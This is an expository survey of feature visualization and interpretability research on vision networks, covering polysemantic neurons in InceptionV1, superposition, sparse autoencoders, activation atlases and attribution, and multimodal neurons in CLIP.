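An image optimized for one neuron is easiest to interpret if the neuron responds to one kind of thing, but many neurons respond to more than one. In InceptionV1, unit 9 of layer mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball that look quite different. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The ball unit responds to several facets of one concept, whereas 4e:55 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that 4e:55 is not responding to some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because its optimized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. "Ball" reasonably describes what the first unit responds to, but no ordinary word covers everything 4e:55 responds to, and an image of only a cat would not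 show that it also responds to cars.

### Bringing out the facets

Optimizing a single image usually produces one facet or a blend of several. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) separated the facets of a class in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*. They grouped the class's photographs by their activations in the last hidden layer, with each group representing a "style" of the object. While optimizing the class image, they let the gradient pass only through the neurons in that layer that were active for the chosen style. The resulting pictures differed in scale, angle, colour or content.

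Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, changed the starting image instead. Their procedure for a class was:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
2. Reduce each set of activations to 50 numbers, then to a point on a two-dimensional map where similar photographs lie close together.
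3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre.
5. Run activation maximization from each average.

For "grocery store", the method produced images of rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For hidden neurons, the researchers used the 1,000 validation images that activated each neuron most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, but from the third layer on, the facets became increasingly different.

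Some of the colour and layout in these pictures comes from the starting photographs, not the neuron. But the search redrew much of the detail and sometimes ended at a different facet from the one it started with. One search started from a stuffed pepper and produced a whole one. For one hidden neuron, searches that started from a photocopier and a truck both produced a yellow dog. The researchers set the number of facets to ten by hand, so that number is not a finding.

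Nguyen and colleagues also visualized a neuron in the first fully connected layer that is hard to classify. It seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The neuron may detect "something underwater", or it may be a mixture of separate detectors. They tried two methods of tracing the activation back to the pixels, one of them the deconvnet, but neither showed which was the case.

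*Feature Visualization* needs no photographs to find facets. It optimizes several images for the same unit at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, it computes a Gram matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

where a_i(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images p and q:

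C = −Σ_p Σ_{q≠p} [vec(G_p) · vec(G_q)] / [‖vec(G_p)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖]

Here vec(G) is the matrix G written as one long list. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. Because of the minus sign, similar images lower the total.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In one image, both channels have an activation of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so all four entries of G are 1. Moving the whole pattern to the second position leaves G unchanged, so the similarity is 1. If the channels are active at different positions, G has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the similarity falls to 2/(2√2) = 0.71. Changing which features occur together is therefore rewarded, while shifting a ball sideways is not.

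The diversity term brought out several types of ball for the mixed5a unit, and cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55. But it rewards any difference between images, including differences that don't affect the unit's activation, so unrelated details such as eyes can appear. It also doesn't divide the images as a person would, by putting footballs in one picture and golf balls in another. An odd object in a diverse set is therefore weak evidence of polysemanticity unless photographs of that object also activate the unit.

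### Cars stored in dog neurons

The layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, which may explain why some neurons are polysemantic.

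A toy layer with two neurons shows how this could work. Neuron A responds to dogs with floppy ears, neuron B to dogs with pointed ears, and a car activates both at 0.71. The last two columns give the activation along two directions:

| Picture | A | B | 0.71A + 0.71B | 0.90A + 0.44B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy-eared dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Dog with pointed ears | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Car | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
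| Both dogs together | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, but a later unit can detect the car by computing ReLU(0.71A + 0.71B − 0.71). This gives 0.29 for the car and 0 for either dog alone. It gives 0.71 for the two dogs together, so the scheme works only if they rarely appear together.

In such a layer, the direction in the fourth column is better to visualize than either neuron. But real layers have hundreds of neurons, and nobody knows in advance which directions are useful.

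### Are random directions as good?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single neurons are more meaningful than other directions in activation space. They ranked images not used in training by their activation along a direction and looked at the top few. In a digit classifier, the top images for a single neuron might share a round lower stroke, while those for a random direction shared a similar feature, such as a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for AlexNet also looked related in both cases. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that information about meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units. Their evidence was rows of images that looked related, with no score or count.

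Bau and colleagues used network dissection to test whether single channels match concepts better than random directions do. They took the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes and multiplied the activations at each position by a random rotation matrix, so that each of the 256 new axes was a random direction in the old space. The number of unique concept detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes turned further. Zhou and colleagues later reported a significant drop in both networks they tested with rotation.

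The rotation does not change the network's accuracy. If the layers up to conv5 compute f(x) and the remaining layers compute g, the rotated layer outputs r = Qf(x), and the rest of the network can compute g(Qᵀr). Since Qᵀ undoes Q, the network's output stays the same. A layer can therefore be equally useful for classification whether or not its individual units match named concepts.

*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. This impression came from looking at optimized images and dataset examples. The essay gives no rates, and its published examples of random directions were chosen for their interpretability.

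These observations are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. The last column of the table is an arbitrary direction. If pictures of both kinds of dog are rare, its top few images will nearly all be cars, and a viewer would call it a car detector. A slightly lower threshold also admits all the floppy-eared dogs, and the direction then overlaps poorly with "car". Looking at the top images tests whether they have something in common, while network dissection tests whether a larger set of responses coincides with a concept on its list, so a random direction can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

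The rotation experiment contradicts the claim that random directions are as good as neurons, at least for matching named concepts. The 80% drop depends on the cut-off for counting a detector and on the list of concepts, but both were the same before and after the rotation. One likely reason for the neurons' advantage is that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that align with neurons.

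Yet the experiment compares neurons only with random directions, so neurons could still be worse than well-chosen ones. Random directions are a weak baseline. In a space of 256 channels, a random direction mixes all of them, with a typical weight of about 1/16 each. In the toy layer, turning the axes by 45 degrees makes one of them the car direction, but a random rotation of 256 axes is very unlikely to produce such a useful direction.

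### Combining neurons on purpose

*Feature Visualization* combines neurons in simple ways. It adds a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and optimizing the sum produces a black-and-white mosaic. It also interpolates between two neurons by maximizing (1 − t)a₁ + t·a₂ for several values of t between 0 and 1. The transitions look smooth partly because an extra term keeps the lower layers' activations similar from one image to the next, so we can learn little about the network from the smoothness. The essay says that its authors have almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

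Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used labels to choose directions. For each of 682 concepts from Broden, the dataset used in network dissection, they learned one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of the filters' thresholded maps outlined the concept. They then compared the weighted sum with the best single filter on held-out images. At conv5 of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the weighted sum did at least as well for 75.7% of the concepts, and for 88.1% when the task was only to decide whether an image contained the concept. Most of the failures involved very small objects or concepts with few examples.

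Outlining a concept in an image worked best with about 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The best single filter for dogs often failed to mark any of the dog in a photograph, which would not be visible in a display of the filter's top images. Individual filters also helped encode several concepts. One conv5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which makes it multifaceted rather than polysemantic.

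The weights for a concept form a vector, and Fong and Vedaldi did arithmetic with these vectors. Of the concepts on their list, "sky" was the closest to "grass" minus "green" plus "blue", but the match was weak, with a cosine similarity of only 0.17.

A direction fitted to labels can also represent something other than its label. *Probing the Probes* trained a classifier to find a direction for "horse" in a ResNet-50, collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second classifier with those images as its "horses". Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way averaged 74% accuracy without ever receiving an example of the concept, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The ordinary directions must therefore rely heavily on things that accompany the concept, such as fields and fences for horses. This weakens the case for fitted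 directions more than Fong and Vedaldi's outlining test does, because outlining penalizes a direction that marks the surroundings.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether directions are the right unit in a nonlinear network, because scaling a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off. In the toy layer, a car at half strength has the same direction as one at full strength, but the later unit receives 0.5 − 0.71 = −0.21, which the ReLU sets to zero.

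### Learning the directions with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where the d_i are learned directions, usually more numerous than the neurons, f_i(x) is the strength of feature i, and b is a constant. In the basic version, training minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus λ Σ |f_i(x)|, a penalty that favours using few features.

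In the toy layer, the penalty can lead to a separate car direction because that direction describes the car with less total strength. Describing the car as a mixture of the two dogs takes strengths of 0.71 and 0.71, which add up to 1.41, while a separate car direction needs a strength of only 1. When the two dogs appear together, however, the penalty favours the wrong description, because describing them as a strong car takes a total strength of 1.41 and describing them correctly takes 2.

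Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of that network. Researchers had already found neurons that detect curves at various orientations, but had found none for some orientations. The autoencoder found curve features that filled several of these gaps, and tests with curves drawn at controlled angles confirmed what the features responded to. It also split a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations into three main features, one for each orientation and a third for both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third was a fault of the autoencoder. This change also means that the features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these cases as examples and does not claim to have tested systematically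 how typical they are.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied k-sparse autoencoders to later layers, including mixed4e, which contains 4e:55. These autoencoders allow exactly 32 active features at a time and have 16 times as many features as the layer has channels. Some features in mixed4b responded only to animals facing left or only to animals facing right, while many in mixed4d and mixed4e were specific to a species. The examples do not include a breakdown of 4e:55. Bozoukov found the optimized images for these features very abstract and used photographs to interpret them, so finding a better direction does not guarantee an optimized image that is easy to interpret.

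*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares neurons with autoencoder features in a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. It scores each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate image model, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best feature of a standard autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. People who compared two sets of images agreed with the score in 79% of cases.

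The gap probably exaggerates the difference. Before weighting the images, the method rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. An original neuron in such a model has both positive and negative activations, so if they range from −4 to 4, an image with zero activation gets a weight of 0.5. The neuron's score therefore averages over nearly every image, and most of them are unrelated. An autoencoder feature is zero for most images, so those images don't count toward its score. A score near zero therefore does not show that the images that activate a neuron most strongly have nothing in common. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no separate image model, which removes another source of error.

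Sparse autoencoders are not always the best way to find directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on an early layer of a ResNet-50, scoring each direction by the similarity of its five top images. Directions found by k-means scored higher than both single neurons and directions from a simple sparse autoencoder. This measure may favour k-means, because k-means groups images with similar activations. But an automatic judge also found it easier to predict which of two new images would activate a direction more when the directions came from k-means, even with less extreme images.

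More recent work tests features by intervening on them. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision model a blank white image, switches on one feature and has a connected language model describe the image. Since the image is blank, the description can't come from objects that merely appear alongside the feature in photographs, but it can still reflect the language model's biases.

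In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of a convolutional aircraft classifier and found that some of the learned features were interpretable, while others were still polysemantic, each mixing several concepts.

Replacing neurons with learned features also loses information, because the features reconstruct the neurons' activations only approximately. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, measured this loss in two image generators. A basic sparse autoencoder accounted for 64% of the variation in the activations of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 81% in the newer FLUX.2-klein-9B. Their own version, in which a feature becomes active only beyond a learned positive or negative threshold, raised these figures to 86% and 96%.

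## Combining visualizations into an account of a whole decision

A picture of a unit or a direction shows what excites it, but not when the network uses it or which answers it supports. In a blog post, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) called this the important thing missing from *Feature Visualization*. A list of active neurons doesn't help much either, since even an expert learns little from "neuron 538 fired a little bit". Their post announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), a Distill essay that combines pictures of units with activations and attribution to follow one photograph through InceptionV1. A year later, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mapped the activations from a million photographs.

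### From activations to pictures

The 2018 essay's main example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. In the layer mixed4d, the network's activations for this photograph form a block of 14×14 positions with hundreds of channels at each. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues make the numbers at one position readable as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network up to mixed4d.
2. Choose a position and sort its channels by activation.
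3. Show the strongest channels as pictures, using an image optimized for each channel in advance, with the activation beside it.

They call this a semantic dictionary. For the puppy, the pictures show things like floppy ears, snouts and fur. The researchers preferred pictures to words because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the ears' droopiness, length and surroundings, and a single word would hide these differences. The method works only if the channels have consistent meanings. Lucid, the software released with the essay, comes with a warning that InceptionV1's neurons are unusually meaningful, and Lucid's makers didn't know why.

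An activation grid shows the whole photograph. It treats all the activations at each position as one direction and optimizes an image for that direction, which gives 196 small pictures, one per position. Optimizing the pictures separately can make the grid look incoherent, with one dog snout facing left and the next facing right. Lucid's *Activation Grids* improves on this by building each picture partly from components it shares with pictures for similar activations. Each picture can still become anything, but similar solutions are easier to find, so some of the grid's smoothness comes from the shared components.

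### From pictures to a class

To estimate how much a channel at one position contributes to a class, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues multiply its activation by the gradient of the class's logit:

attribution = a · ∂S_c/∂a

Suppose a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 at one position, and raising it by 1 would raise the "Labrador retriever" logit by 0.5. Its attribution to that class is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. Attributions can be added up over all channels at one position to show how much the position matters, or over all positions for one channel to show how much the channel matters. The same calculation can link two hidden layers, for example to find which earlier channels made the floppy-ear channel respond.

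Both totals lose information. A position's total doesn't reveal which feature mattered there, and a channel's total doesn't reveal where it was. Showing every channel at every position would avoid this but overwhelm the reader. The researchers therefore used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table of activations A, with one row per position and one column per channel, as a product:

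A ≈ S · C

Each row of C is a group, a fixed mixture of channels, and S gives the strength of each group at each position. All entries are zero or positive. For example, suppose the ear, fur and stripe channels have activations of (4, 2, 0) at one position, (2, 1, 0) at a second and (0, 0, 3) at a third. Two groups reproduce these activations exactly. The mixture (2, 1, 0) has strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions, and the mixture (0, 0, 1) has strengths 0, 0 and 3. The first is an "ear with fur" group and the second is a "stripe" group, and the strengths of each group form a map of where it occurs.

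For the puppy and kitten, Lucid's notebook on neuron groups reduces mixed4d to six groups, optimizes a picture for each and orders them by where they peak in the photograph, from left to right. It gives these attributions:

| Group | "Labrador retriever" | "Tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (leftmost) | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
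| 6 (rightmost) | −2.12 | 0.77 |
| Sum | 4.37 | −0.17 |

Groups 1 and 2 supply most of the evidence for the Labrador, while groups 5 and 6 count for the cat and against the Labrador. Group 4 supports both classes almost equally, so it hardly affects the choice between them. These figures are estimates, and the notebook doesn't check them by removing a group and running the network again.

The groups describe only this photograph, so another photograph needs a new factorization. They also depend on what the researcher factorizes. Factorizing the activations, as here, gives groups that describe what the network detected, including things that had no effect on the answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggest factorizing the attributions to see what caused the answer, or the gradient to see what would change it.

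### How reliable the attributions are

Multiplying an activation by its gradient gives an exact attribution only if the rest of the network is linear. Suppose a logit is the product of an ear activation of 2 and a snout activation of 3, which makes 6. The ear's gradient is 3 and the snout's is 2, so each gets an attribution of 6, and the total is 12, twice the actual logit. Adding the features one at a time instead gives the whole 6 to whichever comes second, so the attributions depend on the order, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call path dependence.

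They argue that it isn't a problem between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. Over longer distances, attribution from the output to high-level features was, in their experience, much more consistent than attribution to pixels. This is plausible because fewer nonlinear steps lie in between, but they give no measurements. For their maps of positions, they also reduced the noise from max pooling by dividing the gradient among all the inputs in a window in proportion to their activations, and they cancelled out the checkerboard patterns. A cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate, as the saliency methods that failed the randomization tests show.

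In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) also found that activation times gradient was prone to noise, so they used integrated gradients instead. In the ear-and-snout example, this method averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) and multiplies it by the feature's activation. Each feature gets an attribution of 3, and the two add up to the correct 6. The equal split is still a convention, because neither feature has any effect without the other.

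### The software

Lucid grew out of the DeepDream code. Its parts correspond to the steps above: a collection of trained networks, objectives such as a channel or a direction, ways of representing the image during optimization, and tools for factorizing activations. Olah and Satyanarayan released it with notebooks that run in a browser, so readers could reproduce the essay's pictures without installing anything. Lucid also includes pictures of InceptionV1's channels, which would otherwise take several hours to compute on a graphics processor.

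According to its documentation, Lucid is research code maintained by volunteers and doesn't support TensorFlow 2, the later version of the machine-learning framework it was written for. The code was last changed in February 2023 and the project is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Other programmers adapted Lucid for the PyTorch framework under the name Lucent.

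### An atlas of a million activations

An activation grid covers a single photograph. To get an overview of a whole layer, Carter and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training images through InceptionV1.
2. From each image, record the activations at one random position, avoiding the edges. This gives a million vectors of, say, 512 numbers.
3. Place the vectors on a two-dimensional map with UMAP or t-SNE, algorithms that try to keep similar vectors close together.
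4. Lay a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Optimize an image for each average.
6. Label each cell with the class to which its activations contribute most on average.

They found that 100,000 activations were often enough. Making an atlas took between several minutes and several hours.

The optimization objective multiplied the usual dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which favors activations that point in the target direction. For example, with the target (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) have a dot product of 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, while the activations (2, 0) have a dot product of 2 and a cosine similarity of 1. With a power of 1, the scores are 1.8 and 2, so the better-aligned activations score higher despite their smaller dot product.

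The atlas of mixed4c, in the middle of the network, has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground and water that merge into one another. Sand and water are separate there, and both contribute to "sandbar". In mixed5b, just before classification, a single picture combines them. For "fireboat", the strongest regions in mixed4d show windows, cranes and water. The windows alone contribute more to "streetcar" than to "fireboat", so the network needs the other features to tell the two apart. The researchers acknowledge that they picked these examples.

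### Noodles, baseballs and sharks

An atlas can also be restricted to the activations that matter to one class. Carter (2019) published one for "ibex" that shows rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues positioned each activation horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and grouped similar activations vertically. A feature far to one side that doesn't belong to that side's class may be a shortcut.

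A comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark" showed a picture resembling a baseball on the shark side. One detector may have responded both to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball". A round metallic shape that contributed to "steam locomotive" also seemed to help the network recognize a scuba diver's air tank. The comparison of frying pans and woks showed noodles on the wok side.

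The researchers then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 40% of images, or about 50% when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that a patch of noodles fooled the network 45% of the time and that some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time. Since any patch might work just by covering the original object, the researchers also compared each one with a patch of random noise.

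These tests are stronger evidence than the atlas itself because they change the image and measure how the network's output changes. They confirm that noodles push the output towards "wok", but they don't test the explanation for the baseball. Testing that would require removing the suspected detector and showing that the patch no longer has its effect. The two faults also differ in kind because, as OpenAI points out, noodles accompany woks without making something a wok, whereas baseballs don't accompany sharks.

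Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and not every comparison revealed a usable patch. Patches are far more reliable when an algorithm optimizes them to fool a network. The atlas was useful as a source of ideas to test.

### What an atlas leaves out

The sample may miss rare features. If a feature appears in one photograph in 10,000 and occupies 1% of the positions there, a million random activations will include it about once. Even if the feature is sampled, averaging may remove it. A cell with 99 activations of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1) has the average (0.99, 0.01), and its picture will show only the common feature. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features in this way.

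An average can also represent something that isn't in the cell. In the earlier toy layer with two dog neurons, the average of one dog of each kind is (0.5, 0.5), which has the same direction as the activations for a car. If the map put equal numbers of both dogs in one cell, the optimized picture would show a car. Showing a few of the photographs from each cell would expose such a mistake.

The map distorts distances because it has only two dimensions. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, while a space with 512 dimensions can hold 513 such points. Some activations that are close in the network must therefore be apart on the map, or the reverse. Carter and colleagues trace paths across the atlas along which, for example, the number of fruits increases, but they caution that they don't know how these paths run in the original space. UMAP and t-SNE can also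 give different maps of the same data. The researchers tried clustering the activations directly but rejected it because the pictures looked worse, which concerns readability more than accuracy.

Atlases also do not line up with each other. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, and comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks reveals little.

### What later tools kept

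In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) combine parts of both essays. They weight a hidden layer's activations by attribution before factorizing them into six groups, so features that don't support the class drop out early. They use up to 60 images per class and show each group as a crop from a real photograph instead of an optimized picture.

They also automated the image-editing test. For each class, they joined six crops into one image, one crop per group, taken only from images that the network assigned to other classes. A ResNet-50 assigned the combined image to the intended class for 710 of 1,000 classes. The crops for "basketball" came from images labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. With groups from an earlier layer, the test succeeded for only 300 classes. Success means that the six features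 together are enough to produce the intended classification, though the network may rely on other features in an ordinary photograph.

Melander and colleagues took up the idea of factorizing contributions. They computed every channel's contribution to the top logit for 50,000 images, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the results to find groups of channels that apply across images. They also ran a causal check, which the puppy-and-kitten table lacks, by removing channels from the network. Removing channels chosen from these groups damaged performance on a class with fewer removals than removing channels chosen by activation.

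Optimized pictures are also still in use. *VITAL* (2025) makes them for concepts that a factorization method found in a ResNet-50. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built atlases for a transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue, and asked four pathologists to name what the pictures showed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for a few broad cancer groups, 0.58 for nine types of colorectal tissue (compared with 0.75 for real images), and 0.11 for finer cancer subtypes. They attribute the drop for subtypes to real similarities between the cancers, since the pathologists also agreed less about the real images. Agreement shows that the pictures are recognizable, but not whether the network uses what the pathologists recognized,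 and the researchers call the atlases exploratory summaries rather than causal explanations.

*NeuronEye* (2026) uses groups of features to change how a model answers questions about images. It sorts the model's sparse features into clusters and illustrates them with the image patches that activate them most. For each question, it selects the relevant clusters and strengthens their activations.

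## Neurons that respond to an idea in photographs, drawings and text

Training on ImageNet labels does little to make a network such as InceptionV1 link a photograph of something to a drawing of it or to its written name. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, learns from captions instead of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each network turns its input into a vector. In every batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of each image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs. CLIP can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing its vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest.

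Training pushes the image network to give similar vectors to film stills, comics and posters whose captions all mention Spider-Man. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single neurons that respond to all of these. They mainly studied RN50x4, a version of CLIP whose image network is a convolutional ResNet, and looked at the channels of its last convolutional layer.

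### The Spider-Man neuron

Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". The image network receives text only as pixels. Goh and colleagues call a neuron multimodal if it responds to photographs and drawings of a subject and to images of the subject's name.

A neuron that responds to an idea in photographs, drawings and text differs from neurons that detect only an object's appearance or only spelling. InceptionV1's unit 483 responds to faces in photographs, but hardly to drawn faces or to text. CLIP also has a few neurons that detect only spelling, including one for "-ing" whose response depends roughly on how many letters of a string would have to change to give "-ing". A neuron for yellow, by contrast, responds to the colour and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", which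 have little spelling in common.

These neurons can respond to loosely defined ideas. Neuron 244 responds to spiders, Spider-Man and other characters from the comics, so "Spider-Man" is only a convenient name for it. Goh and colleagues compare these neurons to the topics that language models learn, and worry that the term "concept neuron" would encourage people to read too much into them. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites another study with similar findings, which identified CLIP features for death and music even though the images that activated them did not look alike.

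### Steering the picture towards a face or a word

To bring out one facet of such a neuron at a time, Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, which lets the researcher choose a theme:

1. Collect images of the theme, such as faces, logos or text.
2. Train a linear classifier to distinguish them from ordinary photographs by the activations of a lower layer. This gives a weight for each activation.
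3. Optimize an image for the neuron's activation plus a term that rewards the theme:

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the lower layer's activations for the image x, f computes the neuron's activation from them, w is the classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) is activation times gradient, which is also how *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates attribution.

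For example, suppose three lower channels, each with an activation of 1, respond to the word "spider", a red mask and unrelated lettering. The neuron's gradient is (2, 3, 0), and the weights for the text theme are (1, 0, 1). The simpler term wᵀg(x) equals 2, and more unrelated lettering would raise it. The faceted term also equals 2, but the "spider" channel contributes all of it because unrelated lettering doesn't affect the neuron. Goh and colleagues found that the faceted term gave much better pictures.

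A face in the resulting picture is weaker evidence than a face in an ordinary optimized image, because the researcher steered the optimization toward faces. The gradient limits this problem, since the term rewards only features that affect the neuron. The neuron's responses to real photographs and printed words are more independent evidence that it is multimodal.

### Sorting images by hand

To see what a neuron responds to at different strengths, Goh and colleagues divided its range of activations into equal steps and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations, as Cammarata had done for curves. About 650 images were sorted this way for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also responded less strongly to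 people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

These figures don't show how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses, so the researchers also searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and compared how the neuron responded to each person.

They also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, judging 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported Goh as saying that most of CLIP's neurons show evidence of multimodality. The sample doesn't establish that, because some interpretable neurons, such as the one for "-ing", aren't multimodal.

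The researchers chose the best-known examples by hand from four models and illustrated each with whichever kind of optimized image suited it best. Most of the people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own, and Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found such a neuron in every model. OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognizes photographs of San Francisco, but that nobody found a "San Francisco" neuron or a clear combination of neurons for the city.

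Some neurons respond to ideas linked only by a superficial resemblance, often in spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" and suggest that the network may have confused the ideas early in training, though they haven't ruled out coincidence. The Spider-Man neuron raises a similar question, because spiders and the superhero share a name as well as a theme.

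### Troubling associations

The same methods revealed prejudices that the network had learned from the internet. OpenAI describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues also found such associations across the whole layer when they compared its activations for pictures of words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words. Excluding words that contain "terror", the closest match they found for "Terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

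A neuron for a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily make the output prejudiced. One that responds to hate speech might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. But some of the associations reach the part of CLIP that compares images with text. The sentence "I feel pressured" gives weight to a neuron for Asian culture, and "I feel confident" gives weight to one for overweight people.

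Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest responses can miss such a problem. One neuron linked to East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength responses, which are far more common, were mostly to people's ethnicity.

### Comparison with cells in the human brain

Goh and colleagues compared neuron 244 to a cell that responded to the actress Halle Berry. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues had found that cell while recording from eight epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). The cell responded to photographs of Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of Catwoman that weren't of Berry.

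Responses to names were uncommon. Of 993 recorded units, some of which combined the signals of several cells, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of these, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object, and only 8 responded to both a person or object and its name. The more recent *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that 86 of 314 selective units responded to both their preferred picture and the matching written name. The two studies used different criteria, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

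Human neurons can also respond to people who are associated with each other. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a cell known for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. This resembles the Trump neuron's weaker response to Pence. Quian Quiroga and colleagues didn't claim that each cell represented only one thing. They showed each patient only about 90 pictures per session, and if each cell responded to just one person, they would have been very unlikely to find a picture that activated a cell so quickly.

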